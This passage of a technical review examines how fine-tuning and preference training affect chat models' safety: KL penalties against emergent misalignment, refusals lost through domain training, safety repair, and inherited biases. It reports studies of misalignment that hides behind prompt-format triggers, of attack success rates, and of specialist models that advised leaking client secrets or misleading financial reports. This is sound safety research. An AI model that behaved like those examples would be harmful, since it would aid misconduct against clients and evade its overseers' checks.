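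A weaker penalty was more selective. At λ = 0.03, broad misalignment from the security data fell by almost half, to 13.79%, while in-domain learning fell by only a tenth. On the code data, the same weight removed 87% of the broad misalignment and left in-domain learning nearly intact. At λ = 0.3, the penalty removed nearly all of the broad misalignment but also most of the in-domain learning.

Nearly all these scores come from single runs, so small differences between methods may be noise. Kaczér and colleagues report the legal model at λ = 0.1 twice, with broad misalignment of 2.21% and 2.96%. The drops in the table are far larger than this difference.

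The quality of the data mattered at least as much as the penalty. When the training data gave good answers to the same kinds of questions, broad misalignment was between 0 and 1.34% even with no defence. A railway that trains only on sound procedures therefore needs this protection much less than one that can't vouch for its data.

### What the penalty cost on harmless tasks

Kaczér and colleagues also built an arithmetic task in which the operators change meaning. In the easiest version, plus and times trade places, so 4 + 2 is 8. In the hardest, all four operators mean something else. Plain fine-tuning raised accuracy on the three altered versions from about zero to 30, 34 and 38%. With the penalty, the model scored 0, 1 and 0%, the same as before training. On arithmetic with the usual meanings, the penalised model scored 48% and the plainly fine-tuned one 37%.

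The second task was answering questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers that rarely appears in chat models' training data. The model scored zero before fine-tuning, 41.60% after plain fine-tuning, and 44.55% after fine-tuning with the penalty. Five runs of plain fine-tuning averaged 40.68%, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The gain from the penalty is therefore probably real, although Kaczér and colleagues don't report repeated runs with it.

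In another experiment, reinforcement learning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, raised a smaller Qwen2.5 chat model's accuracy from 66.33% to 90.66% without a penalty, and to 87.66% with a penalty weight of β = 0.1. These are averages of three runs, and the three-point gap between the two trained results is about as large as the variation between runs. The drop is clear at larger weights, with accuracy at 78.3% for β = 0.3 and 61.3% for β = 1, which is worse than no training.

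### Other defences against emergent misalignment

The penalty's main rival is interleaving, which mixes ordinary chat examples into the fine-tuning data. Kaczér and colleagues added 5% of such examples, either at random or by selection. The selected version takes the examples that deliberately misaligned models find much less likely than the aligned model does, and leaves out refusals. They also tried three other methods:

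- A feature penalty measures distance between the two models' internal activations instead of their output probabilities.
- Persona steering adds an "evil" direction to the model's activations during training, so that the weights don't have to move that way to fit the data.
- Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that it is an evil, malicious assistant, so that the bad answers fit the instruction.

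The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model, averaged over the four harmful datasets. The last column is accuracy on arithmetic with plus and times swapped.

| Method | Broad misalignment | Incoherent answers | In-domain misalignment | Swapped arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 18.1% | 35.7% | 30.0% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 1.3% | 19.2% | 0.0% |
| Feature penalty | 18.8% | 17.8% | 36.0% | 29.4% |
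| Persona steering | 0.8% | 4.1% | 22.8% | 34.9% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 14.0% | 34.6% | 34.6% |
| Random interleaving | 2.2% | 18.5% | 35.5% | 28.5% |
| Selected interleaving | 1.0% | 13.4% | 36.3% | 36.1% |

Selected interleaving best balances preventing the broad damage with letting the model learn. Persona steering does well here but failed in reinforcement learning, where accuracy on GSM8K fell to 38.33% at the strength used in the table. On the larger model, 5% of selected examples protected less well than the penalty on the medical and security data, though 50% protected better.

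Not all the evidence favors interleaving. In a LessWrong post comparing seven methods, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found that adding alignment data to the training mix was not enough to prevent misalignment, and that a KL penalty computed on the alignment data beat more sophisticated methods.

Interleaving may also hide the problem instead of removing it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat. Even with 90% insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembles the training data, 25% were misaligned. Harmless training after the bad data left the same kind of trigger, and so did inoculation prompting. Dubiński and colleagues didn't test a KL penalty, so whether it avoids this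 is unknown. The railway would need to test its assistant with prompts that resemble the doubtful part of its data.

Early stopping limits how far the model moves from the original chat model, and it needs no reference policy. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints throughout training and looked for the last one that was no more misaligned than a model trained on secure code. By these checkpoints, the models had learned 93% of the task on average.

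### Ignorance and contradiction

The penalty stopped the model from learning new operators but not from answering questions in Faroese, most likely because it blocks learning in a field that contradicts what the chat model learned and does much less harm in one that is unfamiliar. This is an interpretation, because Kaczér and colleagues didn't vary the chat model's certainty directly.

The loss supports it. Take a single token that the training data always gives in a certain place, and call its probability p₀ in the reference and p in the trained model. If training weighs the two terms per token, the loss is lowest where

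ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ln( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ) + 1/(λp)

As with whole answers, it doesn't matter how the reference divides the remaining probability, but a model that puts nearly all its probability on a wrong token leaves far less for the right one. Suppose an unfamiliar Faroese word has p₀ = 0.01. At λ = 0.1, p ends up above 0.99, and a ten-token answer comes out right 96% of the time. Now suppose the chat model almost always completes "4 + 2 =" with "6" and gives the target token, "8", a one-in-a-million chance. Then p ends up at 0.69, and ten such tokens in a row come out right only 2% of the time. If the chance is one in a billion, all ten come out right less than 0.1% of the time.

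This calculation is only a rough guide, because a real network shares its weights between tokens. It does suggest that a somewhat smaller λ would have let the model learn the new operators, since p is above 0.99 in all three cases at λ = 0.03. Kaczér and colleagues report results for the arithmetic task only at λ = 0.1.

Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, draw the same distinction in ordinary SFT data. They use "confident conflicts" for tokens to which the model gives low probability while strongly favoring another, and separate these from tokens where it has no strong prediction. When they ignored the conflicts during training on mathematics, the model's score fell to 65.6, below the 68.3 it had before training, so these tokens contained much of what the model needed to learn. They also tested SFT with a KL penalty. With the penalty, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct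 scored 53.6 on mathematics, against 66.5 without it, but the penalty made almost no difference to a smaller and newer model. Their method gives less weight to tokens where the model's prediction is confident. They warn against using it to correct outdated facts, because it would suppress the corrections.

Two results complicate the interpretation. Answers in the Faroese test are phrases from the passage, so part of what the model learned may have been the answer format, and anchoring to a chat model would hardly hinder that. And in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) found that a penalty can hold back learning even where the reference is uncertain. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. Success depended on a few tokens where the original model was much less certain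 than elsewhere. Under the standard penalty, the probability of getting these tokens right kept falling back to its old level. Weighting the penalty by the reference's certainty solved this, but it would keep the full penalty where the reference is confidently wrong.

### A legal and a medical example

Legal labels can also change meaning, much like the swapped operators. Article 111 of Vietnam's Labor Code covered annual leave in the 2012 version but covers weekly breaks in the 2019 version, according to *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026).

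Chinese law makes it easier to judge whether chat models are confident about such things or lack the knowledge. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on court judgments from 2022 to 2024, after China's Civil Code had replaced a set of older statutes. Courts still apply the old statutes to many disputes about earlier events, so the models had to choose both the provisions that applied and the right version of each. All scored above 70% when the new code applied and below 25% when the old law did. Yet when shown a provision, they correctly identified its version 88 to 100% of the time. The models had learned both laws but defaulted to the new one, which fits a confident conflict much better than a lack of knowledge.

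For a firm that handles older disputes, a penalty for moving away from such a model would therefore pull in the wrong direction on the cases that need correcting. Adding a short hint to the prompt about which law applies at which time can partly fix this. Such a hint raised the score of Qwen3-235B, an open model that could serve as a reference, from 15% to 33% on the old-law cases. Including it in the training prompts makes the reference less likely to default to the new code.

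In medicine, the conflicts come from revised guidelines. For example, recent US guidance for one kind of inoperable thyroid cancer recommends immediate radiotherapy or drug treatment, whereas a radioactive iodine scan used to be routine. In *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models*, Huang, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-4B about current cancer recommendations and built training questions from the ones it rejected. Fine-tuning on these questions raised its accuracy on a cancer staging test from 57.6% to as much as 64.8%. Its score on lung cancer questions with a largely outdated answer key fell from 32.7% to 23.2%, as would be expected if new rules were displacing old ones. So a model can learn recommendations it had rejected, at least when training doesn't keep it close to its earlier answers.

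A better prompt seems to help less here than in law. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave Qwen3-4B the updated guideline. The model recognised the revision in 90.8% of its responses but fully incorporated it in only 58.5%. Instructing it to put the revised evidence first made its answers correct more often, but didn't significantly increase how often they fully incorporated the revision.

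Chat models can favour the new code in legal disputes that the old law governs, and outdated guidance in medicine. None of these teams trained with a KL penalty, though, so its effect is still a prediction. If the prediction is right, the harm will be hard to see in the average score. Most of a field's material is either new to a chat model or consistent with what it has already learned, and the penalty would allow the model to learn that material while making the revised rules and exceptions harder to learn. The railway should therefore score its assistant separately on the faults where its rulebook and the chat model disagree.

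### When training continues without the penalty

A model that stayed aligned under a penalty may not stay aligned in later training. According to Kaczér and colleagues' summary, Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that the penalty suppresses emergent misalignment, but that the misalignment generalises again after minimal training without it. They explain that broad misalignment is easier to learn than narrow misalignment. It takes smaller changes to the weights and is a more stable solution, so a model that learned the narrow solution under the penalty tends to shift to the broad one once the penalty is removed.

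Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, independently support the claim that the narrow solution is hard to reach. They varied the learning schedule on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that fitted the data equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere. Good behaviour can also return quickly but may not last. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to realign misaligned models permanently, but this depended largely on differences in answer length. With lengths equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

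The railway will probably update its assistant whenever new fault reports come in. If the railway relied on the penalty to make doubtful data safe, it would have to keep the original chat model as the reference in every later round, or remove the doubtful data. Setting the reference to the latest checkpoint each time would let small departures from the original model add up.

### Whether general refusals cover a specialist field

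Anchoring to a general chat model protects only the refusals that model already has. General safety training teaches a model to decline requests for weapons or malware, but many harmful requests in a profession look like routine work.

*TRIDENT* (Hui, Dong et al., 2025) tested this in law, finance and medicine with 2,635 expert-checked requests that break the professional codes of US lawyers, US doctors or financial analysts. Nineteen models answered the requests, and two other models scored the answers from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance). GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused firmly in all three fields, but several open chat models, including Qwen3-235B and Mixtral, hedged. When asked for unethical legal advice, some declined but then listed general tactics that would serve the same purpose.

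Some specialist models did worst. The Chinese legal model DISC-LawLLM suggested encrypted messaging and anonymous email when asked how to leak a client's confidential information to the press without being caught. A financial model, FS-LLaMA, helped with a performance report that showed only the profitable years. These results show that training on a profession's material doesn't guarantee that a model will follow the profession's ethics. They don't show that specialisation caused the failures, because these models also differ from the chat models in age, size and original training.

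General refusals therefore seem to carry over well from some closed models but only partly from several open ones, and the closed models usually can't serve as the reference. If an open chat model refuses a disguised request to make a signal show clear only one time in five, and the reward doesn't distinguish refusing from complying, then by the odds rule the assistant will have the same 1:4 odds of refusing.

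Targeted training can close much of this gap. Hui and colleagues found that the Llama Guard models, which Meta trained for safety, partly on examples of specialised advice, came close to GPT-4o. They refused harmless requests more often, but by less than 0.3%. The harmful requests in the railway's preference data should therefore include some that only a signalling engineer would recognise as dangerous.

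## Anchoring to a domain-adapted checkpoint

A domain-adapted checkpoint makes specialist answers likely before preference training begins. In the interlocking example, its coverage of correct answers was 40%, compared with 1% for the chat model. The penalty for giving only correct answers is therefore at most 0.9β instead of 4.6β.

Colombo, Pires and colleagues (2024), in *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B*, came close to measuring this gain in the legal domain. They used the same instruction tuning and DPO data on two versions of Mixtral-54B, one of which had first undergone continued pretraining on legal text. That version scored about 7% higher on a legal reasoning benchmark, both before and after DPO. DPO uses its starting checkpoint as the reference by default, so the two runs differed in both, and the gain can't be credited to the reference alone.

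The drawback is that any refusals the model lost while learning the field are missing from the reference too.

### Why lost refusals are hard to restore

*SafeCOMM* (Djuhera, Kadhe et al., 2025) tested a public telecom model, Llama-3-8B-Tele-it, on DirectHarm, a general set of harmful requests. The model gave unsafe answers to 78.2% of them, compared with 12.2% for the general chat version of Llama 3. If a team used the telecom model as its frozen reference and the reward scored safe and unsafe answers equally, then by the odds rule the trained model would still answer unsafely about 78% of the time. To match the chat model, the reward would have to score safe answers higher than unsafe ones by β × ln 26, or about 3.3β.

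At β = 0.1 that is only 0.33, so the penalty alone doesn't resist the repair strongly. Three other things make the repair harder. The 78% is an average, and on some requests the telecom model probably almost never refuses. Preference data from engineers' normal work contains hardly any harmful requests, so the reward may not distinguish the two kinds of answer at all. And once a reference has lost a refusal, it ranks that refusal below the harmful answer in the preference pair meant to restore it. Chen and colleagues found that DPO seldom corrects such rankings.

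### Continued pretraining from a base model

The railway's copy was trained this way, by continuing the original next-token training on a narrower body of text. A base model doesn't reliably answer questions to begin with, so this training mainly risks damaging its general ability.

Liu, Ene and colleagues (2023), in *ChipNeMo*, continued the pretraining of three LLaMA2 base models to build assistants for NVIDIA's chip designers. The corpus of design documents and code contained 24 billion tokens, according to *ChipAlign* (2024). Continued pretraining of the largest model took 20,500 GPU-hours, compared with 1.7 million for the original pretraining. Knowledge of chip design improved substantially, while scores on general academic tests fell slightly. A higher learning rate eventually gave a lower loss but made the models much worse on both chip-design and general tests, except in coding.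 Liu, Ene and colleagues suggest that small updates helped by keeping the models close to the base.

Training on domain text doesn't turn a model into an assistant, so instruction tuning has to follow, and the model's safety depends heavily on the data used in that stage. Djuhera and colleagues tested two telecom models that had gone through continued pretraining and then instruction tuning on a dataset with no explicit safety examples. The models gave unsafe answers to between 73.0% and 88.5% of the requests in two general tests. On TeleHarm, a set of 125 harmful requests that telecom experts wrote for the study, the rates were 43.8% and 50.0%.

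Djuhera and colleagues blame the missing safety examples, but they also argue that telecom text makes harmful behaviour resurface. Their comparison doesn't separate the two causes. A third model, with the same instruction tuning but no telecom text, would show the effect of the text. Yu and colleagues found that the base Llama-3-8B refused only 48% of harmful requests, so the telecom model may have lacked much of this safety from the start.

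### Continued pretraining from a chat model

Continued pretraining may damage the alignment that makes a finished chat model an appealing starting point, including its refusals and its ability to hold a conversation. Liu, Ene and colleagues report that it damaged LLaMA2-Chat's alignment so badly that the result was useless for their tasks, but they give no figures.

The damage probably comes from the format of the data. In chat training, markers separate the user's question from the assistant's answer, and the loss counts only the tokens of the answer. The model learns to follow a question with a reply. A manual has no such markers and few questions, and the loss counts every token, so the model learns to follow each line with the next line of the manual. If training on such text changes the weights enough, a model asked about fault code 4417 may go on to describe code 4418, as the manual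 does. This training can also weaken refusals, since they too are replies to requests.

In *IKnow*, Zhang, Mai and Flek (2025) tested a way to avoid this. They adapted two small chat models to documents from two question-answering datasets, RepliQA (news-style articles) and SciQAG (scientific papers), then asked the models questions about those documents. They scored each answer by how much its wording overlapped with a reference answer. On the articles, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 34.71 before training and 0.2 after next-token training on the raw text that updated all the weights.

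The IKnow method turns the same text into instructions and answers. In one task, the model completes a sentence that has a phrase hidden. In another, it identifies the subject, verb and object of each statement, or writes a sentence from them. With these tasks, the Llama model scored between 35.47 and 36.83 on the articles. Training on the tasks beat training on raw text in 19 of 24 comparisons across both models, both datasets and two ways of training.

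The collapse happened in only one of the eight raw-text runs. The Llama model scored 37.19 on the same articles when Zhang, Mai and Flek trained only a small adapter, and Qwen3-1.7B hardly changed even when they trained all its weights. The scientific papers did almost no damage to either model, perhaps because there were only 50 of them, against 3,000 articles. Each result comes from a single run. The new tasks also train the model on fewer tokens than raw text does, so the format may not explain the whole difference. The test covered only question answering, so it doesn't show whether the rewritten text would also have preserved refusals.

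### SFT on domain examples

SFT uses questions and answers, so it preserves the conversation format, but harmless examples can still make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests. Djuhera and colleagues trained three chat models on telecom questions from datasets of very different sizes. The table gives the share of TeleHarm requests that each model answered unsafely, as classified by the safety model Llama Guard 3.

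| Chat model | Before | 80 examples | 8,000 examples | 600,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2.3% | 14.0% | 10.5% | 28.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.5% | 16.0% | 16.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct | 7.0% | 18.0% | 14.5% | 26.0% |

The dataset sizes include the fifth held out for testing, so 64 training examples were enough to make unsafe answers at least two and a half times as common. Accuracy on telecom questions improved in every case.

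This is partly because refusals depend heavily on the first few words. Djuhera and colleagues compared their tuned Llama-3.1 models with the base model, token by token, on harmful requests. The predictions differed a lot at the start of the answer and then quickly became similar. So once a tuned model is past the opening, for example after writing "I cannot, but", it continues much as the base model would. Training on domain examples teaches the model to start with the substance of an answer, which makes the words that open a refusal less likely.

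*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2026) found that some harmless examples damage safety much more than others. From a set of 15,000 general instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on either the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients or the 3,000 with gradients closest to the median. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 3.2% to 15.1% with the large-gradient examples and to 4.9% with the median ones. The large-gradient examples also left the model further from the original chat model than the median ones did (a KL divergence of 0.14 versus 0.06) and closer to the pretrained model (0.51 versus 0.68), so harmless fine-tuning can partly undo the chat training.

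The large gradients came mostly from examples with a very short answer where the chat model would have written a long one, though the shortest answers didn't always produce the largest gradients. The railway's fault reports are terse, so training on them may cause the same problem.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) compared three fine-tuning datasets and found that the one with one-word answers, film-review sentiment, harmed safety least. The team first trained the base model LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 safety examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that only sounded dangerous, with helpful answers. They then fine-tuned separate copies on 5,000 examples of school mathematics, 5,000 of film-review sentiment or 10,000 of Python code. They measured attack success, the share of harmful requests that get an unsafe answer, averaged over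 three general test sets.

Attack success was 66.0% after training on mathematics and 46.4% after code, but only 6.2% after sentiment. None of the examples was harmful, so this isn't emergent misalignment. The results disagree with those of Bach and colleagues, possibly because this model had a short course of safety training instead of full chat training, so its habit of giving long answers, which the labels contradict, was weaker. The railway has to measure the damage because it can't predict it from the subject of its examples.

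### Several domains in turn

A company often adapts the same model more than once. The railway might adapt its model to signalling, then rolling stock, then timetables. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) studied such a sequence by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 5,000 examples from each of five fields in turn. Its safety score averages the refusal rate on 200 harmful requests, a TruthfulQA score for truthful answers, and a score for the absence of social bias, all expressed as percentages.

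| Training | Start | Medicine | Law | Code | Finance | Science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 91.4 | 78.3 | 61.5 | 43.6 | 32.7 | 24.9 |
| With 10% safety data | 91.4 | 82.5 | 73.8 | 64.8 | 57.2 | 50.9 |
| SafeAnchor | 91.4 | 89.8 | 87.1 | 85.2 | 83.4 | 81.6 |

Over the first three fields, average performance on the domain tasks rose from 38.2 to 62.7 with plain fine-tuning and to 61.4 with SafeAnchor. The order of these fields made little difference, and plain fine-tuning ended between 40.5 and 44.9 in all six orders. Mistral-7B-Instruct followed the same pattern, falling from 88.7 to 39.2.

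The size of the fall is hard to interpret because Guo and colleagues combine refusals, truthfulness and bias into one score. Even with perfect results on the other two parts, a starting score of 91.4 requires at least 74 on TruthfulQA, which is surprisingly high for a model of this age and size. The steady decline is better evidence than the absolute level, and the score isn't directly comparable with attack success rates reported elsewhere.

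SafeAnchor uses 500 safety examples to find the directions in the adapter's weights that matter most for safe behaviour. During domain training, it removes most of each update's component along those directions. It also penalises KL divergence from the previous domain's model on the safety examples. After each domain, it tests the model on 200 harmful requests and runs a short repair if the refusal rate has fallen more than 5% below the original.

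Restricting the updates raised the score after three domains from 44.2 to 82.4, and the KL penalty added 1.3 points. The penalty's reference changes with every domain, so each new reference includes the performance losses from earlier rounds, and only the test compares the model with the original. The score still fell by about two points per domain.

A penalty for moving away from a fixed reference doesn't necessarily make a fine-tuned model more resistant to attacks. Bach and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn, with and without a KL penalty towards the original chat model. Averaged over the four stages, the penalty changed attack success from 36.7% to 33.5% on Qwen2.5, from 44.2% to 43.6% on Llama-3.1 and from 16.6% to 17.8% on Qwen3. These changes are well within the variation in the results.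 Training on the examples whose gradients were closest to the median worked better, with attack success of 10.2%, 18.3% and 6.0% respectively. Kaczér and colleagues had far more success with a similar KL penalty, but their training data was harmful.

### Three published domain models

#### SaulLM: law

Colombo and colleagues started from Mixtral base models with 54 and 141 billion parameters. They continued pretraining on more than 500 billion tokens, mostly legal text, with about 2% general text to limit forgetting and 5% mathematics to preserve reasoning. They then instruction-tuned the models on about a million general instructions and synthetic conversations about legal documents. They ran DPO from the instruction-tuned legal checkpoint, which by the usual default was also the reference policy.

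The preference data combined general sets with invented legal scenarios, for which another Mixtral model chose the better answer by accuracy, relevance and logic. DPO improved performance on most kinds of legal task but lowered some interpretation scores, often because the automatic marking mishandled longer answers. Earlier, *SaulLM-7B* (2024) reported that models aligned with general-purpose DPO tended to do worse on legal tasks than their instruction-tuned counterparts. This suggests that the content of the preference data matters, as well as the choice of reference policy.

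The published tests cover legal reasoning and legal knowledge, and Colombo and colleagues concede that their models follow general instructions slightly less well than the official chat models. They report no test of how the models respond to harmful requests. If the instruction tuning left gaps in the model's refusals, the reference had the same gaps, and the criteria for the legal preferences were not designed to close them.

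#### ChipNeMo: chip design

After continued pretraining, Liu, Ene and colleagues tuned their models on 128,000 general chat examples and about 1,400 from chip design. They also tried SteerLM, which labels answers with qualities such as helpfulness and trains the model to write answers that match given labels. Engineers rated the SteerLM version of the design assistant 0.62 points higher on a seven-point scale. Both methods imitate example answers, so training started from the domain-adapted checkpoint but used no reference. ChipNeMo therefore can't show what a domain-adapted reference does, though it is sometimes an obvious example for a company like the railway to follow.

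#### Aloe Beta: medicine

In *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025) included safety data in the preference stage. They fine-tuned four Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 base models on two million examples, about 80% of them medical, and merged each fine-tuned model with the official chat version of the same model. DPO started from the merged model, with β = 0.1. The first stage used about 250,000 medical, general and safety pairs, and the second used only attempts to trick the model into harmful answers.

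They split the first stage into five parts and started each part from the result of the one before. By default, the reference would also have moved forward each time, as in Kim and colleagues' stepwise DPO. The table compares the finished models with the official chat versions. The attacks come from S-Eval, an independent safety benchmark.

| Model | Medical accuracy, official | Medical accuracy, Aloe | Attack success, official | Attack success, Aloe |
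|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 67.9% | 17% | 22% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.0% | 70.4% | 29% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8% | 80.9% | 15% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 80.3% | 82.5% | 14% | 8% |

The two large models became roughly twice as resistant to attack as the official versions without losing medical accuracy. The small ones gained little or got worse. A domain-adapted starting point can therefore lead to a safer model than the general chat version, at least at 70 billion parameters. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues give no safety scores for the merged models before DPO, so it isn't clear how much of the safety came from the earlier merge with the official chat model.

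### Adding safety data before freezing the reference

A domain-adapted checkpoint can still serve as the reference. The losses happen before preference training, so a team can repair the checkpoint first and then freeze it. The most direct evidence comes from Djuhera and colleagues, who took the telecom models with the highest rates of unsafe answers and gave them one more pass of instruction tuning, this time with 2,500 safety examples mixed in. Unsafe answers from the Llama model fell from 78.2% to 15.5% on DirectHarm and from 43.8% to 13.9% on TeleHarm. The other telecom model improved by similar amounts. Accuracy on telecom questions dropped by at most 1.3 points.

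The repaired Llama model still answered TeleHarm requests unsafely about twice as often as the general chat model, which did so 6.5% of the time. But it would be a much better reference than the unrepaired model. To raise the rate of safe answers on DirectHarm to 95%, the reward for safe answers would have to exceed the reward for unsafe ones by 1.2β, instead of 4.2β before the repair.

Small amounts of safety data also worked for Alssum and colleagues. They reused some of the original safety examples during domain training, at 5% of the size of the domain data. Their best method, dark experience replay, also stores the safety-trained model's output scores for those examples and penalises departures from them. Attack success stayed at or below 0.7% after training on mathematics, sentiment or code, but accuracy in mathematics fell from 24.8% to 22.0%. Methods that use no stored safety examples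 were less reliable. One that protects the weights most important for safety left attack success at 44.8% after training on mathematics.

Alssum and colleagues then made the test harder by replacing 10% of the domain data with harmful examples. Simply mixing in safety examples kept attack success between 5.8% and 7.2%, compared with 77% to 87% for plain fine-tuning. Replay did slightly better, and on the mathematics data it kept attack success at 3.5% with only 50 safety examples. However, the replay models refused between 9% and 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, against about 1% after plain fine-tuning. A model aligned to a reference that refuses such requests would learn to refuse them too, so the safety data for the railway should include some of these requests with helpful answers. Alssum and colleagues had included such examples in their initial safety training, but the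 examples they replayed were all refusals.

The results from Guo and colleagues are evidence against relying on a single repair. With 10% safety data in every round, the safety score was 82.5 after training on one field but only 50.9 after five. Some of that loss may be in truthfulness or bias, which refusal examples probably wouldn't protect. Even so, a mixture that works for signalling alone may not preserve safety after several updates, and the railway would need to retest the checkpoint after each update before making it the new reference.

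None of these teams ran preference training on domain data against the repaired checkpoint and then measured refusals again. The odds rule predicts that the repair would last, but only if the reward doesn't favour unsafe answers. The railway can improve its chances by adding the safety examples when it tunes its copy on worked examples, which it has to do anyway. Djuhera and colleagues saw no notable gain from adding refusals written for telecom, so general examples may cover most of what is needed. The railway should still test the checkpoint on its own list of dangerous signalling requests before freezing it. A score such as RewardRank, which helps choose among SFT checkpoints, would miss a loss of refusals unless its preference pairs included such requests.

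## Which biases pass from the reference to the trained model

A bias here is a systematic tendency in the reference that the reward doesn't correct. For example, a domain checkpoint that refuses every dangerous signalling request may still assume that all engineers are men, or recommend a procedure that the railway withdrew years ago. The odds rule implies that such a bias persists where the reward scores biased and unbiased responses equally, and that training amplifies it where the reward scores biased responses higher.

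Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, work out the amplification for one common case. Suppose raters like an answer partly because it sounds familiar, so that the reward is the answer's true quality plus α × log π_ref(y|x). The optimum then becomes

π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(1 + α/β) · exp( r_true(x, y)/β )

If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and two equally good answers with odds of 3:1 in the reference have odds of 9:1 in the trained model. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal correctness ratings from HelpSteer, a dataset of human judgments, raters found the more typical answer more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5.

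Putting 0.57 into the formula at β = 0.1 gives an exponent of 6.7, which is almost certainly too high. The fit used log-probabilities per token, and if the reward depends on their average, the exponent for two 200-token answers is only about 1.03. The evidence for the direction of the effect is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

### Biases by source

Base models contain social stereotypes and much more knowledge of some countries and languages than of others. Barnhart and colleagues found that nearly every model they tested associated less prestigious jobs with African American English. Chatbots also apply different countries' rules depending on the language of the question. This is harder to trace to pretraining, though text in each language does describe different institutions.

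Chat models used as the reference pass on needless refusals and flattery. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that base models almost never follow cues such as a user's stated opinion, and that alignment tuning makes the matching direction in their activations three to five times stronger. Long answers probably come from the preference stage. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), the models that score answers scored the wordier answer higher 60.1% of the time and the more structured answer higher 89.5% of the time.

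Chat training also narrows variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) sampled 16 answers per prompt from 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The two chat versions kept 34% and 38% of the base model's diversity, while versions trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base kept 93%. Some of the loss is welcome because it comes from removing wrong answers. Among correct answers alone, 83% of the drop remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a coding test. In story writing, one chat version used a more varied vocabulary than the base model but told more similar stories, so a count of distinct words would miss the narrowing. The reinforcement-learning stage had no KL penalty, so these figures show how diverse each model would be as a reference,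 but not how much of the narrowing a penalty would pass to the trained model.

**Domain-adapted checkpoints** pick up the errors, outdated rules and mix of patients or clients in their corpus. Training on current cancer guidance made Qwen3-4B agree less with an outdated answer key, and training on an old corpus would presumably make a model agree with it more. The contract system that proposed a US-style clause for a German contract got that bias from its client mix. If most of the railway's fault reports come from a depot with one make of interlocking, the railway's copy of the model will tend to assume that make when an engineer doesn't name one. The reward may not correct this, because the engineers who compare the answers could work at the same depot.

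### Racial bias under DPO, ORPO and RLOO

In *Aligning to What?* (2025), Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues tested whether preference training removes biases against African Americans. They trained adapters on the base model Llama 3 8B with DPO, ORPO and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out, a reinforcement learning method that compares each sampled answer's reward with the average for the others). The preference data was Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues. They also ran DPO on Mistral 7B, on other preference datasets and for three epochs instead of one.

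The test for covert bias uses pairs of tweets, one in African American English and one in Standard American English, some of which match in meaning. It places each tweet into a prompt that doesn't mention race, such as "He says '...'. He is", then measures the probability of words for personality traits and jobs. A word's association score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its probability after African American English to its probability after Standard American English, averaged over many tweets. A score of 0.69 means that the word is about twice as likely after African American English. A separate test for overt bias names the racial group.

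Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with Standard American English. The three methods hardly changed this pattern, though they changed the overt biases more. Mistral had a different pattern, which DPO also left largely intact. Meta's chat version, Llama 3 Instruct, came closer to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike, but associated most traits of every kind with Standard American English.

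These results fit the odds rule, since few comparisons in the preference data depended on dialect. They also show that a bias can pass to the trained model without a reference. ORPO has no reference and changed the pattern somewhat more than the other methods, but the starting weights were enough to preserve the pattern's general shape.

Barnhart and colleagues also ran DPO after SFT on 100,000 general instructions. The table gives the average change in association scores ± standard deviation.

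| Words and test | DPO on the base model | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Traits, same meaning | 0.175 ± 0.031 | 0.053 ± 0.005 |
| Traits, different meaning | −0.026 ± 0.201 | 0.044 ± 0.005 |
| Traits, race named | −0.365 ± 0.232 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| Jobs, same meaning | −0.022 ± 0.074 | 0.077 ± 0.009 |
| Jobs, different meaning | −0.239 ± 0.309 | 0.081 ± 0.013 |
| Jobs, race named | 0.190 ± 0.796 | −0.025 ± 0.019 |

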